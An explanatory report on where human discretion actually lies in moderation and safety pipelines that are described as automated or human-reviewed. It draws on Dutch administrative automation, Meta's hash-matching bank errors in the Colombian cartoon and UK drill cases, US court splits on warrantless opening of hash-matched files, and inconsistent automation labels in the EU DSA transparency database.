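# Where human judgment sits in AI safety processes described as automated or human-supervised

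## What discretion is and how a description can misplace it

Companies that build and run large AI systems make many safety decisions, such as which posts to take down, whether an attempt to make a model misbehave succeeded, and whether a new model is ready for release. In public, they usually describe the process as automated, as human-supervised, or as the application of a fixed rule or score. Outsiders rely on that description to work out who is responsible and where a mistake could have been made, and they can end up looking at the wrong step. For example, a process that runs day to day without people may follow from a choice one employee made months earlier, and a reviewer who signs off every case may have no practical influence on the outcomes.

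Discretion is room to choose between outcomes that the written rules leave open. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, places official decisions on a range from a fully specified rule to an almost free choice. Vancouver's dog licences are near the fully specified end, because an owner who pays and fills in the form gets one. The city's muzzle rules for aggressive dogs leave more discretion, because someone has to judge whether a dog has a known propensity to attack without provocation.

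This section uses three more terms to describe where such a judgment falls. A pipeline is the sequence of steps, by people and machines, that leads from an input to a decision. A decision point is a step where a different choice would have changed the outcome. A threshold is the score above or below which a system acts or a rule applies.

Discretion and decision points do not always occur together. A clerk who types the wrong date of birth into a benefits form may change the result, even though the rules gave the clerk no choice of dates. A committee may be free to write whatever it likes in a report that no later step uses. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the second problem in terms borrowed from computability theory, modelling the process as a machine that pauses at certain points to consult a person. The consultation is a "real query" only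 if the process forks there and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. This test leaves out the power to halt the machine, but a decision point includes it, because stopping a launch changes what happens.

### In the loop, on the loop, or absent

Companies use "human in the loop" to mean a person who reviews or approves what a machine proposes before it takes effect, but they use the phrase loosely. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found technology companies applying it to people who give a chatbot instructions, take over at key moments such as payment, or check finished work.

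*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect unless the person contributes to it. With a human on the loop, the system makes decisions by default, and the person can prevent or change them. If the person falls asleep, a system that needs approval stops, while one that allows thirty seconds for a veto carries on.

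In some processes, nobody can step in before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux's example is a self-driving car. The driver must confirm each lane change (a gate) and may override the route (a switch), but emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene. A person who can adjust the braking sensitivity or the trigger distance still affects every future emergency stop. Baum and Laux count this as an "anticipatory" form of on-the-loop control if someone can inspect how the system behaves and revise the setting while the system is in service. Setting thresholds in AI safety processes is often this kind of control.

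The right label therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. No human takes part in a single emergency stop, but people are involved over a year of emergency stops, inspections and adjustments.

The label also leaves open how much the person contributes. Chiodo and colleagues compare three versions of a route planner. One shows the driver a single route to accept or reject, another offers several routes to choose from, and the last consults the driver throughout, from the destination to the number of stops. All three involve a human, but the driver's influence on the route varies widely. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, a person who must click "approve" is in the loop even if they click mechanically, but this does not by itself make them an overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, likewise warn that an overseer's presence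 does not make oversight reliable.

### From street-level to system-level discretion

This problem arose in public administration decades before it arose at AI companies. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described "street-level bureaucrats", the welfare workers, police officers and others who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He argued that their daily decisions in effect become the policy. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how computerization changed that discretion in two parts of the Dutch state.

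The first was student grants. Officials originally knew many applicants personally and judged each one's talent and need. They sometimes gave women less, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department refused support to a student seen arriving by car. Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgment. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. A person looked at an application only if the student objected.

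The handling of speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. Under the new system, cameras recorded the violation, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computers generated fines of fixed amounts from the files. A prosecutor saw the case only on appeal.

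Bovens and Zouridis use the term "screen-level bureaucracy" for the middle stage, in which staff work through a computer that proposes or makes the decision. In the final stage, the system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases, and the organisation is built around its systems designers. Bovens and Zouridis see these designers, and the legal and policy staff who work beside them, as the new equivalent of street-level bureaucrats. These staff choose the definitions, make vague terms precise and decide which databases to connect. Their choices can be contested, as when an administrative court rejected how designers had interpreted the rules on students' travel expenses when coding them.

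Moving discretion also changes what it can do. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out that a front-line official can soften a rule for one person, whereas softening an encoded rule means redesigning the system. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that front-line discretion lets officials adapt decisions to complex or novel situations. The same discretion also lets officials act on their personal views.

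Two of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020), by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens. Computers had made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, and by the time of the paper they were making about 90% of decisions on the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Officials handled the rest, but the tax returns they judged were selected by built-in fraud-risk rules that people elsewhere had designed. The decision rules had become almost untraceable. The systems had grown over many years, and even the IT experts could not separate the rules from the administrative process around them.

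The claim that discretion moved has critics. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that operating staff kept room for interpretation after automation and that the computer system hid it. Staff can also steer a result through the information they enter. Formal authority did not move either, since a minister or senior manager still has to approve each new application that the engineers propose. These objections are compatible with the original finding if it is read as a claim about influence, with designers gaining a great deal, front-line staff losing most but not all of theirs, and managers keeping formal approval. McCann adds that the algorithm itself never has discretion, because it contains only meaning that somebody programmed beforehand, so the discretion has to lie with the people around it.

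It is less certain how far the Dutch cases apply to AI safety processes. Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to "decision factories" that apply legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and found that laws with an if/then structure were the easiest to automate. A moderation system that scores millions of posts also handles many cases, but often without such clear rules, and a committee deciding whether to release one model has neither the volume nor the rules.

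### Where choice can sit

Between the first draft of a rule and its effect on somebody, there are at least seven places to look.

- Writing the rule. This includes translating it into code, as with the students' travel expenses.
- Choosing examples and labels. Many AI systems learn from cases that people have already sorted, and the sorting takes judgment. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot about tiredness and poor concentration. Annotators, the people or models that label its replies as better or worse, have three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. Which reply they prefer depends on how they rank the three, and nothing in the principles supplies the ranking.
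- Setting the threshold. The car's braking sensitivity is one case, and the score at which a platform removes a post is another.
- Selecting what gets reviewed. The Dutch fraud-risk rules did this for tax returns.
- Granting exceptions. Before 1990 a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. The new law took that power away.
- Interpreting the result. A judge who receives a risk score for reoffending still has to decide what the number means for parole.
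- Approving the action. The grant officer's button belongs here, and shows how little the approval may amount to.

A choice made early in the pipeline usually affects many cases, none of which the person making it sees, while a choice near the end usually affects only one.

### Three kinds of misdescription

A company may call a process automated even though people make decisions before or after the automated step. In the Dutch speeding fine system, computers turn the file into a penalty, but people chose where to put the cameras and how much each offence should cost, and a prosecutor rules on appeals. "Automated" describes only the step between those decisions. In cruder cases, people also do the supposedly automated step. The US Department of Justice charged the chief executive of Nate, a shopping app that advertised AI purchasing, with fraud, alleging that the true automation rate was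 effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand.

The opposite error is to call a process human-reviewed when the machine's output determines the decision. This was the case with the Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) coins its title by analogy with greenwashing. The term refers to language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human in the loop without saying what the human does. The paper suggests asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is any evidence of that effect. Organizations can benefit legally from being vague about this, because some rules apply only to fully automated decisions.

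Finally, a company may call a process rule-governed even though someone judges whether the rule applies. Canada's 1917 income tax act contained a formula, but one of the inputs, as McCann notes, was a "reasonable allowance" for depreciation, and the minister decided what was reasonable. Written principles for AI models leave similar room for judgment. Buyl and colleagues examined two collections of human preference labels widely used in safety training and found that annotators had excessive latitude and often used it arbitrarily. They warn of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles gives a false sense of compliance while the labels actually shape the model's behavior.

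Any of these misdescriptions may be false, meaning that the record contradicts a statement in it, or merely incomplete. An incomplete description may be true in every sentence and still lead a reader to the wrong decision point because it omits a step. Presto, a US company that sold voice ordering to drive-through restaurants, made both kinds of misdescription. It falsely said that its own AI product eliminated human order-taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, had processed the vast majority of the orders. Presto also reported a 95% rate of "non-intervention". The law blog Cooley PubCo (2025) explains that this figure counted orders completed without help from restaurant staff, even if someone else had helped. The figure was true under that definition, but the SEC treated it as misleading.

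A single payroll record can refute a claim that no people are involved, but an investigator has to reconstruct the pipeline to find what a description omits.

### A threshold and its reviewers

Suppose a platform uses a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, to score a million posts from 0 to 1 on how likely each is to break the rules. The platform removes every post that scores above 0.90, which comes to 20,000 posts. One employee lowers the threshold to 0.80, and removals rise to 50,000. Human reviewers then check 5,000 of the removed posts and restore 200, so the override rate (the share of machine proposals that reviewers reverse) is 4%.

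The employee changed the outcome for 30,000 posts and the reviewers for 200, a ratio of 150 to one. Some of the 200 will be posts that the new threshold caught, but subtracting them barely changes the ratio. Even if the reviewers read all 50,000 removals, they would restore only 2,000 posts at their current reversal rate. They would have to reverse 60% of the removals to match the employee. The reviewers also can only restore posts, not remove them, because posts that score below the threshold never reach them.

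The platform could truthfully announce that trained people review its automated removals, but the most important omission would be the employee who set the threshold. The count treats all posts as equally important and does not show whether 0.80 was the better setting. It also does not prove that the employee had discretion. If company policy required the lowest threshold at which 95% of removals are correct, the employee would have done a calculation, and the discretion would lie with whoever chose 95% and whoever labelled the test posts as correct or incorrect removals.

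## How image matching repeats one reviewer's decision

In the example of the lowered threshold, one employee changed the outcome for 30,000 posts by choosing a number. A reviewer can affect a similar number of posts by judging a single picture if the platform keeps a matching bank, which stores digital fingerprints of images already judged to break the rules. Software uses the fingerprints to find copies. A platform can truthfully call the removal of each copy automated, but the software is applying a decision that a person made earlier about a different post.

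### From one judgment to many removals

The steps below draw on two documents about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) is a decision by the Oversight Board, the outside body that rules on disputed moderation at Meta. The other document is a comment on the same case by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group in Washington.

1. A user report or an automated flag brings an image to a reviewer, who decides that it breaks a rule.
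2. Software turns the image into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint.
3. The platform places the hash in a bank. Each bank belongs to one policy, or to part of one, and has an action attached. It may delete copies, cover them with a warning screen, or leave them alone because reviewers have already cleared the image.
4. Software computes the hash of each new upload, and sometimes of posts already on the site, and compares it with the bank.
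5. If the hashes match, the system takes the bank's action.

People use judgment in the first step, and again when they choose the bank's action and decide whether it should scan old posts. After that, nobody makes a new judgment unless the user appeals or the bank's matches only inform a human reviewer's decision. The software cannot recognise a new image that breaks the rules. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that it also ignores context. A photograph of bodies after an attack has the same hash whether it appears in a post that glorifies the attack or in a news report.

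Hashes differ in how strictly they match. With an exact hash, any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so a match means two files are identical. The Center thought Meta was probably using perceptual hashing, which still finds a match after small changes such as a watermark or a rotation. Someone has to set the threshold for how much difference the system should tolerate.

Leaving an image out of a bank is also a choice. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes two deepfake nudes of public figures. Meta banked the image resembling an American woman, relying on media reports. The image resembling an Indian woman had no such coverage, and Meta did not bank it until the Board asked.

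### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. The cartoon imitated the National Police crest and showed three uniformed figures beating and kicking a person on the ground. It carried the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Meta removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022. By then it had three views, and nobody had reported it.

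Meta told the Oversight Board that a human reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against violence and incitement. It later accepted that the cartoon broke neither rule.

The system also removed copies that other people had posted. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210, or 98%. Each successful appeal restored a post but left the cartoon in the bank, so the system would still remove the next copy.

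The number of removals and successful appeals triggered Meta's alert for this situation around the time the Colombian user lost the post, and the alert went to an engineering team. Meta had still not reviewed the entry when the Board raised the case a month later, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the image. Meta then restored the post, reversed all the other removals, and cancelled the associated penalties.

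The human appeal reviewers were nearly always right, but they had little influence on the outcome because each decision applied to one post, while the entry in the bank applied to every copy. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommended letting moderators challenge an entry directly and letting users appeal the banking of their content as well as its removal.

The decision does not specify how many people made the original mistake or when the cartoon entered the bank. Meta said that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind, so either two people misread the cartoon, or the safeguard was missing or failed at the time.

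The total number of removals is also secret. Meta spent a long time checking how many posts the bank had removed, then barred the Board from publishing the number because, it said, the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The public knows only that there were at least 215 removals. Meta eventually reversed every removal, including the five that survived an appeal, so by its own account the bank's error rate for the cartoon was 100%, not the 98% success rate of appeals.

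### What Meta changed

The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta, but its recommendations do not. It made three of them:

- Reassess banked images that attract many appeals and many successful appeals.
- Limit the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it from the bank.
- Publish error rates for wrongly banked content, broken down by policy.

Meta's replies appear in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page last updated in June 2023. Meta listed the first recommendation as "implementing in part" and explained that the change would be gradual because no single team runs all the banks. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a group of matched posts after a small number of successful appeals so that someone can look again. A record of 210 wins in 215 appeals would trigger any plausible version of this. Teams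 also move cleared images into "ignore" banks to prevent further removals, which repeats a single human judgment in the user's favour.

Meta said that for some established banks, its staff pull out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. It planned to set timing standards for every bank, though not the same one for each, and to share them with the Board.

Meta refused the third recommendation and said it would give no further updates on it. It argued that matching is one part of a larger system, that a later step may correct an earlier error, and that figures for individual banks could mislead without context. The first two points are reasonable, since the error rate of one step is not the error rate of the whole system. But in the Colombian case, the later steps corrected only the posts whose owners appealed and did not fix the cause. As for the third point, the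 Board had asked for figures by policy, not by bank.

The 2023 page mostly records plans. It does not give the appeal rates that trigger a review. The Oversight Board had said it would count the first recommendation as implemented only once Meta disclosed those rates and confirmed that the checks covered all its banks of violating content. When the Board retold the case in 2024, it credited Meta with several reforms made at the Board's urging, such as warnings that let users edit a post before a possible removal, but none of these concerned the banks.

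Some matching errors begin with a technical fault rather than a reviewer's decision. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that in the first quarter of 2022, Meta restored more than 413,000 pieces of content that it had wrongly flagged because of a bug in its matching technology. Meta said in its replies that some teams were building a tool to tell technical faults from human ones. Anyone tracing responsibility needs that distinction, because the two kinds of removal look the same to users.

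### A police request and 164 removals

Meta admitted that adding the cartoon to its matching bank was a mistake, but it defended its first judgment in the case covered by the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022). In January 2022 an Instagram account that promotes British music posted 21 seconds of a video by the rapper Chinx (OS). The track was drill, a kind of rap in which performers often describe or boast about violence. London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta to request a review of every post containing the track, warning that the track could provoke retaliation between gangs.

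Meta's internal guidance required two signals before its staff could treat the lyrics as a "veiled threat". The primary signal could be a reference to past violence, and Meta found a reference to a 2017 shooting. For the secondary signal, the target of the threat or someone with local or expert knowledge had to confirm that the reference could be threatening. The police, who had reported the song, also provided this confirmation.

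The Board agreed that the lyrics referred to past violence, but found too little evidence that a song about a shooting five years earlier posed a threat in 2022. Meta had also misread some of the slang, taking "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts read them as "gun" and "shot". Even so, the Board accepted that reasonable people might disagree about whether the clip was a threat.

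Meta manually removed the original post and 52 others, including the artist's own. It then added the clip to a matching bank, which removed another 112 copies by late August. Platforms now report counts of removals by method to the EU. In such a count, the 112 would probably appear as automated and the 52 as manual, although all 164 followed from the same police request and the same reading of the lyrics.

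Because of an error at Meta, the account's owner was able to appeal, which users normally cannot do when a specialist team has made the decision. An ordinary reviewer found no violation and restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta removed it again. Meta says it blocks such appeals because ordinary reviewers lack the specialists' context. That is a fair point about accuracy, but blocking appeals also means that nobody independent of the first decision could normally overturn it.

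The removal put Chinx (OS)'s account over the penalty limit, and Meta disabled it. Six months later an automated process permanently deleted the account, even though the Board was already considering the case.

The police have considerable influence over which songs Meta and other companies examine. According to corrected figures that the Metropolitan Police gave the Board in January 2023, the force made 992 requests to social media and streaming companies to review or remove content between June 2021 and May 2022. All of them involved drill music, and 879 led to removals. Meta received 28 of the requests and removed content in response to 24.

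### United States v. Wilson

A company can remove a matching copy without anyone opening it. US courts disagree about whether a police search can also rely on a match when no one has opened the copy. US law does not require companies to look for child sexual abuse material, but a company that finds it must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that forwards the reports to police. NCMEC received 18.4 million reports in 2018.

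*United States v. Wilson*, decided in 2021 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, began with one such report. In June 2015 Google's software matched four images attached to emails in Luke Wilson's account to hashes in its bank and automatically sent a report. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments. An agent in San Diego opened all four without a warrant. He described them in applications to search Wilson's email account and home, where officers found a drive holding thousands of abuse images. The trial court convicted Wilson and sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

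The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to obtain a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private parties. Under the "private search" doctrine, police may repeat a search that a private party has already carried out, as long as they go no further. Two Supreme Court cases show the limits:

- In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), delivery staff had opened a damaged package and seen bags of white powder. Agents who looked at the bags again learned nothing new, so the second look needed no warrant.
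- In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a package of films had gone to the wrong recipient, who read the explicit labels but could not view the films. The FBI needed a warrant to watch them.

Prosecutors argued that Wilson's files were like the opened package because Google employees had already viewed matching images. The Ninth Circuit thought they were closer to the unwatched films. Google's report labelled each file "A1", an industry code for a sexual act involving a prepubescent child. By opening the files, the agent learned what they showed, and he used those details to get the warrants. He also intruded further on Wilson's privacy than Google had, because no person had looked at the attachments before him.

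The court added that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Wilson therefore kept his privacy in his own file even though a Google employee had once viewed somebody else's, and even if the two files were identical. The judges compared the situation to finding papers in one person's house with a note saying a neighbour had the same papers. Police would still need a warrant to seize the neighbour's copies.

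The evidence about the first judgment was also thin. It came mainly from a two-page statement by a Google manager, who said that company lawyers had trained the reviewers to recognise child pornography as the law defines it. The record did not include the training materials, the name of whoever had judged the original images, or an explanation of how the hashing worked. It also lacked the original images, since Google appeared to keep only the hashes. The government had therefore not proved that the files were exact duplicates, but the court said that a warrant would have been necessary even if it had.

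The Ninth Circuit threw out the evidence and vacated the conviction. A California appeals court had reached the opposite result in 2020 about the same four images. The courts disagreed about what police could do with a match, and neither ruling prevented Google from matching, removing or reporting files.

### Courts that accept the first judgment

Two federal appeals courts had already ruled for the government in similar cases. The Fifth Circuit reasoned in 2018 that opening a matched file only confirms what the match suggested, like a field test on a suspected drug. The Sixth Circuit rejected that comparison in 2020 but reached the same result, because the defendant had not challenged a finding that hash matching was highly reliable.

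The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) goes furthest in defending the first human judgment. As the court described the process, a Google employee views and classifies a file, and a computer later recognises the same file elsewhere. In the court's view, the computer merely saves a second person from having to confirm the first person's conclusion. The court concluded that there was "virtual certainty" that police would find nothing else of significance, and cited estimates that two different files share a hash less than one time in a billion.

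The Eleventh Circuit also rejected the comparison with film labels, because a person writes a label to describe a film, whereas software computes a hash from the ones and zeros that make up the picture. On personal rights, the court held that the match linked the earlier judgment to the suspect by showing that the same file was in his account.

This reasoning is persuasive on whether two files are identical, but a match does not show that the first reviewer classified the original correctly. The Tenth Circuit had noted in 2016 that either the hash match or the employee who judged the original image could be wrong. The Colombian cartoon shows why the second risk matters, since the software recognised the image correctly but every removal was a mistake. A reviewer is much less likely to misjudge an obvious image of child abuse than a political cartoon, so this risk is a weaker objection in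 *Brillhart*. But the likelihood of misjudgment depends on the material and the reviewer's training, which the billion-to-one figures do not measure.

The Second Circuit, in *United States v. Maher* (2024), and the Fourth Circuit, in *United States v. Lowers* (2026), have sided with the Ninth Circuit. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) left the question open three weeks after *Brillhart*. *Johnson* involved videos, and Google's video-matching tool flags a file if any part of it matches known material, even if that material has been slightly modified or mixed with innocent footage. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had extended the doctrine to inexact matches and declined to do so itself. One judge would instead have relied on Google's terms, which had warned Johnson that the company might monitor and report his files. He compared the software to a drug-sniffing dog,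 which is not human but is trained by humans.

| Court and case | Do police need a warrant to open an exact match that nobody at the company viewed? | Result for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, *Reddick* (2018) | No | Evidence allowed |
| Sixth Circuit, *Miller* (2020) | No | Evidence allowed |
| Ninth Circuit, *Wilson* (2021) | Yes | Conviction vacated |
| Second Circuit, *Maher* (2024) | Yes | Conviction stood |
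| Fourth Circuit, *Lowers* (2026) | Yes | Conviction stood |
| Eleventh Circuit, *Brillhart* (2026) | No | Conviction stood |
| D.C. Circuit, *Johnson* (2026) | Undecided; the matches may have been inexact | Conviction stood |

Defendants often lose their cases even when the court agrees that the search was unlawful. Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don't Negate 4th* reports that Maher's conviction was upheld under the "good faith" exception, which lets courts admit evidence from an unlawful search if the police reasonably believed it was legal. In Johnson's case, the detective later asked for a warrant, but a magistrate judge told him he did not need one because a Google employee or contractor views content before adding its hash to the bank.

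Courts in Wisconsin are also split. In September 2025 a federal district court there held that police needed a warrant to open a matched file that no company employee had viewed, and it refused to apply the good-faith exception, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). But Wisconsin's supreme court ruled for the state in a case about a matched Snapchat video. In June 2026 the state urged the US Supreme Court not to review that ruling, according to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026). In October, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, lawyers for another defendant, asked the Court whether a company's terms of service allow police to open users' files without a warrant (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari, Blocker v. United States*, 2026).

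### What abuse reports record about human viewing

These cases depend on whether a person at the company opened the particular file, a detail that most descriptions of content moderation omit. Companies can record this in their reports to NCMEC. Google sent 19 reports about Johnson's account, listing about 220 files, and noted that none of its employees had viewed them. Sometimes a Google employee or contractor checks a match before the report goes out, and sometimes the software sends it unchecked.

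In *Brillhart*, Google reported four files. Its staff had viewed three, and it had identified the fourth by its hash. The officer who received the report understood that nobody had reviewed the fourth file when Google made the report, but that a person had earlier reviewed a file with the same hash and judged it to be child pornography. Yahoo, which also reported Brillhart, had a person check every file.

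If a record says a person "reviewed" the content, it could mean the original image, the reported copy or both, and under the Ninth Circuit's approach only a review of the copy helps the police. Companies and defendants sometimes disagree about what happened. In a 2025 Second Circuit case, a defendant named Young sought a hearing on whether a Facebook employee had looked at the reported photograph before the police did.

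Whether a company employee has seen a reported image can also change what investigators do. The San Diego task force in Wilson's case used to open reported images either way, but by the time of the litigation it was getting a warrant first if no employee had seen them. The task force can tell from the note in the report which procedure to follow, but not how carefully anyone judged the original image.

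### When a careful first judgment is enough

A platform has good reasons to judge an image once and repeat the result. It can give the first decision to trained staff, require two of them to agree, and treat every copy alike. Staff also don't have to look at the same disturbing material repeatedly.

Repeating one reviewer's decision can produce as many mistakes as reviewing each copy separately. Suppose users post each of 10,000 harmless images 100 times, and reviewers wrongly condemn a harmless image 2% of the time, roughly the rate at which Meta's appeal reviewers misjudged the cartoon. If reviewers judge all one million posts separately, they will wrongly remove about 20,000, or about two copies of each image. If they judge each image once and bank the ones they condemn, they will wrongly bank about 200 images, and the system will remove all 100 copies of each, which is also about 20,000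 posts.

A bank mistakenly removes 200 images from the platform altogether, and reposting them does not help, whereas separate judgments leave up almost every copy of every image. But the bank needs only 1% of the human work, and correcting one entry can fix 100 mistakes. The total number of mistakes also depends on which images reviewers get wrong. If they are more likely to misjudge popular images, such as a cartoon that spreads during a protest, the bank will do more damage than separate review.

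The defence therefore relies heavily on correcting mistakes. This failed in the Colombian case, where appeal reviewers identified the mistake 210 times but the entry stayed in the bank. A more careful first judgment would have helped, but no reviewer is always right. A second reviewer adds less protection if the same feature misleads both, as a police crest could plausibly do in a bank for criminal organisations. A seeded test, which puts known errors into reviewers' queues, could measure how often both reviewers miss them.

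Some correct decisions should not be repeated automatically. A bank compares images, so it can only repeat a decision that depends on the image alone. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that platforms automatically remove only the most egregious material, which breaks the rules in every context, and send other matches to a person. The drill clip would not have qualified for automatic removal, because Meta's decision rested on what the police said about gang tensions in January 2022. The bank was still removing copies months later without anyone asking whether the danger had passed. Inexact matching can also apply a reviewer's decision about a clip to a longer video that contains it, even though the reviewer has not judged that video.

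Child sexual abuse material fits the defence best. It is illegal almost regardless of who posts it or why, and Google trains its reviewers on the legal definition. Reviewers still have some discretion, because the industry's categories require them to judge whether a child has reached puberty and whether an image without a sexual act is "lascivious". A company may reasonably delete copies based on a reviewer's earlier judgment. Letting police open a private file based on that judgment goes further, and courts disagree about whether it is allowed.

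Park (2025), in a *Columbia Law Review* note, warns against applying the legal framework for this material to other crimes, such as drug offences, and argues that courts should follow the narrower approach of the Second and Ninth Circuits. A photograph of pills would have the same hash whether it came from a dealer, a pharmacist or a worried parent.

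## What platforms report as automated in the EU's moderation database

The Digital Services Act, an EU law adopted in 2022, requires platforms that restrict a user's post or account to send that user a statement of reasons. According to *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), the statement must describe the restriction, the facts and grounds behind it, and the ways to contest it. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the content or deciding what to do about it.

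Platforms send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each record has 35 fields (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*) but leaves out the moderated post to protect privacy, so outsiders cannot check whether a decision was right. They can see which platform made the decision and whether it called the decision automated. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, found both facts in every published statement.

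### The two automation fields

Platforms report automation in two fields. In the first, they answer yes or no to whether automated means identified the content. In the second, they mark the decision as not automated, partially automated or fully automated. Under the Commission's guidance, "fully automated" applies only when the entire decision process ran without human intervention.

The guidance does not define where that process begins and ends. Before software removes a post, someone may have put a matching image in a bank or set the threshold. Afterwards, staff may check a sample of removals for mistakes. Each platform has to decide whether any of this counts as human intervention.

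The people who choose which automation label to report may be far from the moderators. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) cites Instagram's 2024 risk assessment, in which Meta acknowledges that it generated some of its database submissions afterwards from system logs. If so, somebody had to decide which log entries correspond to which label, and that one decision could set the automation field on millions of records.

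Vargas Penagos (2025) concludes in *Platforms on the hook?* that the Act allows automated moderation and does not require a person to review every decision. The Act therefore does not discourage platforms from admitting to automation. It requires them to disclose their use of it in their terms, in their replies to people who report illegal content, in statements of reasons, and in periodic transparency reports.

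The transparency reports give totals for the same moderation work that the database records case by case, so researchers can compare what a company reports in each.

### The first hundred days

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, made that comparison for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. They analysed all 353.12 million records the platforms submitted between 25 September 2023 and 2 January 2024, and checked them against the platforms' first transparency reports under the Act. The last column below shows results from a later study by two of the same researchers, which covers the second half of 2025.

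| Platform | Database, late 2023 | Platform's own report, 2023 | Database, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | No record marked as automated in any way | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts automated | Nearly all records marked as not automated |
| Facebook | None fully automated; 99% had automated detection and a partially automated decision | About 94% of removals automatic | None fully automated |
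| Instagram | None fully automated; 93% had automated detection and a partially automated decision | About 98% of removals automatic | None fully automated |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automated | 45% of removals automated, excluding ads | 91% fully automated |

X's figures are the hardest to reconcile. In its report covering 54 days from late August 2023, X counted about two million actions on accounts and 56,000 on content. The percentages it gave imply that software took roughly 1.5 million of those actions. X also said that it sometimes acts on a model's output without human review.

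One possible innocent explanation is that X submitted only the cases that people handled. It submitted 466,400 records in the 100 days, less than a quarter of the number of actions it had reported for a period about half as long, and labelled every record as illegal content. But X also recorded every decision as taken on the day the user created the content, which Trujillo and colleagues considered very implausible without any automation. It classed 99.8% of the material as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, although its own report mostly described spam accounts, violent speech and abuse. The database cannot show whether X misreported deliberately or carelessly.

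TikTok's figures differ in the opposite direction, with more automation in the database than in its report. The report covered only September 2023, and TikTok acknowledged that the report lacked detail. The two periods overlap only partly, but it would be surprising if the automated share had doubled within a few weeks.

The timing of decisions is a rough check on the labels. LinkedIn submitted far fewer records at weekends, which fits its claim that people made most of its decisions, although its users are also less active then. YouTube's records were less convincing. On 5 October 2023 it recorded 732,400 restrictions, more than six times its daily median, and almost all were disabled ads that it marked as handled without automation.

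These problems also affect claims about EU moderation as a whole. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million records from the database's first four months and concluded that platforms enforce the vast majority of moderation decisions automatically. They are probably right, but the finding depends on the platforms' own labels, and TikTok alone supplied 52% of the records in the 100-day audit.

### What changed by 2026

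Very little changed in the first year. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024. In the last 100 days of that period, X still marked 99% of its records as purely manual and still reported no delay between a post's creation and its removal. The difference from 2023 was not statistically significant.

The Commission then introduced common templates for the transparency reports, starting with data from 1 July 2025, and adjusted the database to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first results, including 630.27 million database records from the second half of 2025. All eight platforms still had substantial inconsistencies between their reports and their records.

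The new templates require platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation. X reported 98.84%, yet in the database it was still marking nearly all its decisions as made without automation.

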